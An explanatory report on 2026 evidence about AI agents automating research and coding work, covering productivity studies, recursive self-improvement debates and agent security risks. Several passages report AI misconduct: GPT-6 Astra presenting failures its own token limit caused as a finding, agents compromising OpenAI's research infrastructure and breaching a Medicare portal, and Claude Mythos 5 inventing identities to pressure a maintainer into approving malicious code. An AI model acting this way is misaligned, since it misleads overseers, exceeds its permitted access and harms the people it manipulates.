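*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch Automation Reports, a set of regular tasks at Epoch AI such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Agents have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI grades their work by the criteria it would use for an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the agent.

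Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with an average of 65%. No task was done to the employee standard, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. This was still an improvement on February, when an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate parts of his own job and the AI failed at all of them.

A 65% score may overstate how much of the work the agents did, because the items they missed may be the hardest ones. The agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a staff designer made a simple one.

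GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set each model's token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own limit had caused them.

The limit takes seconds to fix, but to notice it, someone has to ask why so many answers were blank. A checklist can easily give such errors too little weight. An agent might earn credit for running the experiment, making the charts and writing a clear report, and lose credit on only one item for a wrong conclusion that makes the rest worthless.

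Epoch AI removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because agents had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing the task was sensible, but it holds the average down. If the task had counted as a sixth category with full marks, the leaders' average would have been about 71%. When a test drops each task once agents master it, the score can stay flat while agents take over more of the work.

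### OpenAI's records of delegated research

OpenAI has much more data of this kind because its researchers give work to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete these tasks without a person stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results by how long a person would need:

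| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Nobody designed these tasks to suit an automatic grader, so the improvement is good evidence that agents have become more useful for real research work. But the tasks changed over time, unlike those in a benchmark, which are the same for each new model.

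Agents' success depends heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Monitoring mostly means watching for known signs of trouble, while serving code has to be fast as well as correct and work with a large existing system.

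With a gap this wide, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers delegated only these two types of work, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 36% to 47%. The Rundown AI's article on OpenAI's September report says that troubleshooting and monitoring had in fact grown as agent activities. OpenAI cautions that both better models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the rise.

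The bias can also run the other way. As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, including ones they would not have tried before. If researchers always delegated tasks they thought agents had an even chance of completing, the success rate would stay near 50% however good the agents became. Researchers can also try tasks that agents are likely to fail, because when four agents are running at once, one failure may lose the researcher very little time. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. The median researcher used $2,400 of computation a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

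Sorting tasks by length only partly controls for the changing mix of tasks, because a three-hour task in October may be harder than one in March. The changing mix could therefore make progress look larger or smaller than it is. OpenAI could check this by setting aside a fixed sample of past tasks and having each new model attempt them.

The success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help are included. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so including them more than doubled the success rate. A researcher may be satisfied to get a day's work done by answering one question, but that task counts in the table as a failure to finish alone.

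OpenAI's September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November figures do the same, the true success rates could differ noticeably from the reported ones. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and 37 of the other 80 succeeded. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The figure is a share of all that work, weighted by working time, rather than a success rate, so it can rise because people delegate more, even if agents succeed no more often.

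### Naam's gap between benchmarks and workplaces

Ramez Naam argues that company records like these contradict the best-known forecasts of AI progress. He estimates the METR time horizon implied by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and compares it with the horizon in the company's own records. At 80% success, the benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as one from Google. The horizon forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, is more than 110 times as long as either internal horizon.

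These ratios compare each company's records with the estimate for a matching model. Naam gets a larger gap by using the best model available on 1 September, which he estimates has an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. Records from two companies are better evidence than records from one, but Naam has little data from Anthropic, and he addresses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead.

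OpenAI's published success rates offer a rough check. METR's formula has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness of the curve, so two success rates are just enough to calculate both. Using the midpoint of each time band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

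The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's, so his method does not explain why the horizon is so short. The 80% horizon also barely grew, which fits his claim that the gap at 80% is widening. But the 50% horizon in OpenAI's records rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is only somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's latest tasks.

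The two estimates still differ in level by a factor of about 18. METR's tests suggest that the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, while OpenAI's records give 2.2 hours. Several differences between the two measurements could account for much of that gap.

METR repairs or removes broken tasks, but researchers also delegate tasks that would fail at any length because the instructions are unclear, access is missing or the idea cannot work. If a quarter of tasks were like this, no agent could succeed more than 75% of the time, so even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Such tasks affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one, which makes the ratio of 33 a poor measure of how much less able agents are at work. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he answers.

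METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while a company would naturally consider how long its own staff need. If an employee can do in one hour what takes an outsider four, the same task counts as one hour in the company's records and four hours in METR's suite. A fourfold difference would reduce the gap at 50% from a factor of 18 to between four and five. The employee's time would still be the right measure for deciding what to delegate, even though the difference would not mean that the agent lacks any ability.

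METR and OpenAI have different standards for finished work. METR mostly requires agents to pass automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing code in its review study. OpenAI requires agents to finish real work without help. An agent can do everything in the instructions correctly and still fail OpenAI's standard if the researcher left out something that an employee would ask about. This limits how useful the agent is, but clearer instructions could fix some of these failures without a better model.

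Recorded horizons depend on which tasks people delegate. Researchers who save agents for difficult problems will record shorter horizons than those who delegate mostly routine monitoring. A change in these habits also affects the recorded growth rate. If people began delegating harder tasks between March and October, OpenAI's records would understate how much the agents improved.

Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates rather than test results, because he converts one score into another. The horizon scale is exponential, so a small conversion error can change the horizon a lot. Such an error could raise or lower the ratio, but it is unlikely to remove a 33-fold gap.

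Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a week does not mean a company can give an agent a week's work and expect it to be finished. He plausibly explains the gap by noting that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer because those are easy to grade. But his ratios combine the agents' weaknesses with differences in whose time is measured, what counts as success and which tasks people choose. They are better evidence against converting benchmark horizons directly into job automation than against the claim that agents have improved. A direct test would have agents and people from outside the companies attempt a sample of the delegated tasks under METR's rules, with the companies' own staff judging the results.

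Outside research and software, comparing time horizons may not make sense. On the Remote Labor Index, the models tested in July did no worse on projects that took professionals longer. They still could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours. An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects of every length has no 50% horizon, because its success rate never reaches 50%. If that rate rose to 55% at every length, its horizon would be longer than any project in the index.

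## Whether coding agents make developers more productive

Writing code is only part of a developer's job. Developers also have to decide what the software should do, review each change, fit it into the existing system and maintain it for years. An agent can write good code quickly and still leave all of this other work to people.

Developers who use coding agents produce far more code than before, but the increase in finished software is smaller. In the largest study, coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by 30%, while use of new apps did not increase. Researchers know less about how much time agents save, partly because many developers now refuse to work without them, even for pay.

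### Why a capable agent may not raise output

Suppose a new feature takes ten hours: two to specify it, four to write the code, two to review it and two to integrate and test it. An agent that writes the code instantly cuts the total to six hours, so the team can finish 67% more features. If the agent's code takes two extra hours to review, the total is eight hours and the gain falls to 25%. If review and corrections take four extra hours, there is no gain. Code that is hard to change adds maintenance work that may not show up for months.

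It is also hard to use coding agents well without specifying the work. In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, success depended on how well people understood the problem they were trying to solve, not on whether they had trained as programmers.

Studies of productivity measure different outcomes, and a gain in one need not lead to a gain in the next.

| Outcome | Typical measure | Main evidence |
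|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Hours to finish a given task | METR's two trials |
| Code produced | Lines of code or pull requests | One company's records, GitHub activity and Anthropic's figures |
| Software released | New versions of a program | Releases on GitHub |
| Value to users | Downloads and ratings | Four app marketplaces |

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

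The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They could use AI on 136 of them but not on the other 110. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

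METR had developers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, because AI can increase the amount of code without getting more done. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed. Counting lines would have suggested a large productivity gain, even though the work took longer.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Developers also said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects.

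The developers were free to ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so they could have avoided much of the slowdown if they had judged correctly when to use it. Some may have accepted the slowdown because they found working with AI less tiring, which is a real benefit that a measure of time leaves out.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with 96 engineers at Google, estimated that AI features cut the time spent on one complex task by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. Becker and colleagues suspect that developers gain more from AI in unfamiliar code and small new projects than in large projects they know well.

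METR measured the 19% slowdown in a small group of developers using tools that are now badly out of date, so it is not an estimate for today's agents. The gap between how fast the developers believed they were and what METR measured is still a good reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In it, 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

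The main problem was that many developers were reluctant to do half of their tasks without AI, as a trial like this requires. More developers now refused to take part, which probably removed those who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

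Leaving out a modest number of tasks could make the measured saving much too low. Suppose the tasks that developers held back would have taken 20% of their working time, and AI would have halved that. If AI saved the measured 4% on everything else, the overall saving would be about 13%. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. The average saving in METR's data was 6%, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

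Agents also make time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some struggled to say how long each task had taken. If a developer supervises four agents for four hours and each agent finishes one task, the developer could reasonably record either one hour or four hours per task.

METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Developers' refusals to work without AI are also weak evidence. They show that developers strongly prefer to work with AI, but developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

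Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but again rely on self-reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that respondents' median estimates were a gain of 3 times in speed and between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work. The gain in value should be smaller than the gain in speed, because people use AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

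### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records can cover years of ordinary work, and developers don't have to give up AI for the study. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company that gave its developers AI tools with no spending limits. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

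The company roughly met its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

AI may not account for all of that increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and increased further with use. Their main estimate was that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the rise occurred in the same months for users and non-users. Because it could be due to AI tools that affected both groups, such as AI review tools, or to something other than AI, they put AI's total effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

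Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two alternative methods gave average adoption effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but the difference may be partly because productive developers use AI more.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have responded to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers also submitted more new features and bug fixes, though He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code.

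AI users gained 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI did little for experts working on mature projects. The company had many new projects and generous budgets, so He et al. consider its results an upper limit for the industry.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, which is weak evidence against a sharp drop in quality. A team undoes a change only after someone has noticed a problem, and developers often fix a bug with a new change instead. Code that works but is hard to maintain would not show up in this measure.

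### Review as the bottleneck

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by moving review to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
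| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size. When reviewers have no spare time, faster coding can only lengthen the review queue.

On projects with high standards, a team that relies on tests and quick approvals may accept a lot of work that a careful reviewer would send back. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code that passed the tests. Less human review also gives developers fewer chances to learn about parts of the system they did not write. It is not necessarily harmful, though, because AI reviewers may catch many of the same faults and some changes never needed close attention.

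*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but those who used AI for review still had difficulty with the volume of reviews. Interviews suggest that growing volume led them to adopt AI review, rather than the reverse.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI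 closed without explicit review. Approval was faster for contributors who were not among the code's main authors than for core members.

### From code to releases and users

A company that merges twice as many code changes does not necessarily release twice as much software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, through three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return a pull request.

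One study matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. A comparison with current non-users would be less reliable, since many may use AI privately. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

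The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool at each stage of production.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort, such as review or design. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

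G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ is how easily extra material from the earlier stage can replace effort at the next. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, and unlimited code would raise it by about the same amount.

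The ceiling depends on human effort staying fixed. Developers who write less code by hand can spend the time saved on review, and better agents may take over some of the reviewing too. The model therefore explains why gains shrink today without setting a permanent limit.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished software, and the true gain could be larger than 30%. A team that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule but put three times as much into each version. Many companies update their websites continuously, without formal releases, and the study could not cover most internal company software.

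Demirer and colleagues examined whether people used the extra software, using data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

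This is the most direct evidence on value to users, and it is discouraging. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The measure also excludes improvements to existing apps, where established companies may put most of their extra effort.

### What it means for Claude to write 90% of the code

AI companies' own figures are much larger than any of these gains. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed before its planned stock market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Between July and September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024 (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*).

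The 90% figure measures Claude's share of the code, not how much more the company gets done. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 90 and the engineer writes 10, output has not changed. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 900, output has risen tenfold. Claude's share is 90% in both cases. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI also wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and the number of pull requests per developer had roughly doubled.

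Anthropic's share shows that its engineers rely heavily on Claude and find its code good enough to keep using it. But the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a large set of changes. It also does not give the share of Claude's code that reaches users without human edits.

The 45-fold increase measures volume, and the two figures probably count different things. If volume rose 45-fold and people still wrote 10% of it, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. More likely, Claude's share of the lines is well above 90%, or a contribution can be any length.

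Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's products. If both reports count code the same way, the volume per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. A change in what Anthropic counts could explain part of the increase.

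Estimating the human effort needed for each change would be more informative than counting lines. Epoch AI has tried this with the public code of Codex, using three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor merged more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of work. Some of those days may include work from earlier in the week, but that alone would not explain why they are becoming more common. The estimates measure only the effort needed to reproduce a change, so a feature that nobody uses can count as much as one that thousands of people need.

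## The case for treating agents as an urgent priority, and the case against

Some researchers, officials and AI company leaders want urgent action on agents before anyone can prove how large their effects will be. They argue that agents already speed up AI research and threaten computer security, and that institutions change too slowly to wait for proof. Their critics mostly agree that agents are improving fast, but expect people and organisations to change how they work much more slowly. The security argument has the firmest evidence, because it rests on what agents have already done. The argument about AI research is plausible, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it.

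### Do agents speed up AI research?

The argument about research runs as follows:

1. Agents now do a substantial share of the work of building new AI models.
2. As a result, models improve faster than they used to.
3. Better models make better agents, which can do even more of the research.
4. Safety work and human oversight may not speed up as much.
5. Therefore, companies could soon have models that people cannot control, and governments should prepare now.

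Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building AI as a leading concern and called on the industry to slow down, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI advances faster than people's ability to control it, while others hope that RSI could produce a breakthrough in safety research.

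Agents now do a lot of the research work at OpenAI. The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research agents were running for a combined 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo that GPT-5.6 would be a better choice than a human research intern for most tasks.

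That doesn't mean agents do an intern's job dependably. In OpenAI's latest six months of data at the time of the announcement, a person had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. Running time is also a poor measure of output, since an agent that works all night and fails still adds to the total. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people decided which ideas to pursue.

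Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August relies on ratings by the company's own models. Even if the estimate is accurate, that share is too small to explain a large speed-up by itself. If Claude took over 26% of the work people used to do and finished it instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come partly from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

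Counts of code don't measure how much that help is worth. Even Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, says its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain. METR (2026) calculated that an eightfold rise fits two very different situations. In the first, extra code is a poor substitute for other research work, such as choosing experiments. Researchers spend the time they save on that other work, so code output rises eightfold only if coding becomes at least 23 times as fast. In the second, extra code is very valuable, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Demirer and colleagues found that extra code was a poor substitute for human effort in ordinary software, which fits the first situation better.

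Staff surveys have similar problems. Anthropic employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the gain is very unlikely to equal that of everyone working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether models are improving faster comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For the assessment, a team equal to about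 two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

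Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace, could explain the results for public models alone. The acceleration is therefore clearest in unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

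METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks broader ability. Some news coverage made the finding sound broader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has added four fifths of the old pace, and Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times its old level, the same 80% share means AI has added about a third of the old pace.

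Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

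There are still reasons to take the assessment seriously. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had criticised the company before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. One team member also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

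Anthropic's public figure was lower. In August the company said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the document's private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The assessment doesn't establish that the loop will keep accelerating. AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate,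 and computing power may also become a tighter limit.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning. Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. An early warning of this kind is a good reason to prepare, but much weaker evidence that loss of control is close.

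### Agents as a security risk

The security argument is that agents can break into well-protected networks, sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for, and cost little to run, so companies and governments need better defences whether or not AI research is speeding up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has drawn this conclusion and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

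The main evidence for urgency comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest range, without human help, in every completed run. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route in for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of AISI's easier ranges, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

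Twelve successes in 12 runs mean that the true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. The result is weaker evidence about real networks, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company whose staff watch for intruders might have stopped the models. Another evaluator, Irregular, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on challenges rated hard rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

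Customers can't normally use a model without its safeguards, so the range result overstates what an ordinary attacker can do today. That protection may not last, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found early in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it does not predict whether they will match the most recent jumps in capability.

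Agents have also caused trouble without an attacker. For example, one breached the Australian Medicare portal. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Bot Mutiny reports that in an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real GitHub maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from it.

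The same skills can help defenders. If an agent can find a way into a network for $168, the owner can pay for the same search and fix the weakness first. But an attacker needs only one way in, while the owner has to fix every serious weakness without breaking systems that people use. Hospitals and local governments with old software and few technical staff will find this hardest and need the most time to do it.

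### Why waiting for proof may be costly

Supporters of early action argue that agents' abilities can grow several-fold in the time it takes to pass a law or replace a vulnerable system. They add that clear proof of serious harm tends to come after the harm, and that some preparations take little effort compared with what they could prevent. They conclude that institutions should start preparing before they have proof. OpenAI makes a similar argument, saying the public needs to see how AI is driving research inside companies early enough to inform debate.

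AISI's experience supports the point about speed. Its Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed the projections. Over a two-year legislative process, task length would grow eightfold at the earlier rate and about 34-fold at the later one.

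The strength of the argument depends on what the preparation costs. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L that has a probability p of happening. The measure is worth taking if

p × L > C

If a precaution's drawbacks are a hundredth as large as the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 1%. If they are half as large, the chance has to be above 50%. Uncertainty is therefore a poor excuse for skipping precautions with small drawbacks, such as limiting what an agent can access. A long halt to AI development would delay benefits as well as risks, so it needs much better evidence.

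Lawmakers who act early may also rely on the wrong measure. A law written in 2025 might have used SWE-bench Verified scores to trigger stricter oversight. Within months, OpenAI abandoned that benchmark because of faulty tasks and memorised answers. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring companies to report several kinds of evidence and letting a regulator update the tests.

### The argument that organisations set the pace

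Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the most developed case against treating faster models as the main problem. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But a new ability has effects only when people use it, which often requires new working methods, professional rules and laws. They argue that the slowness of people and organisations to change will limit the pace of this transformation more than progress in the models will.

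Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think it is a mistake to ignore the trials and expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, but also a mistake to assume that trials can't change. They want to ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet, and argued that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

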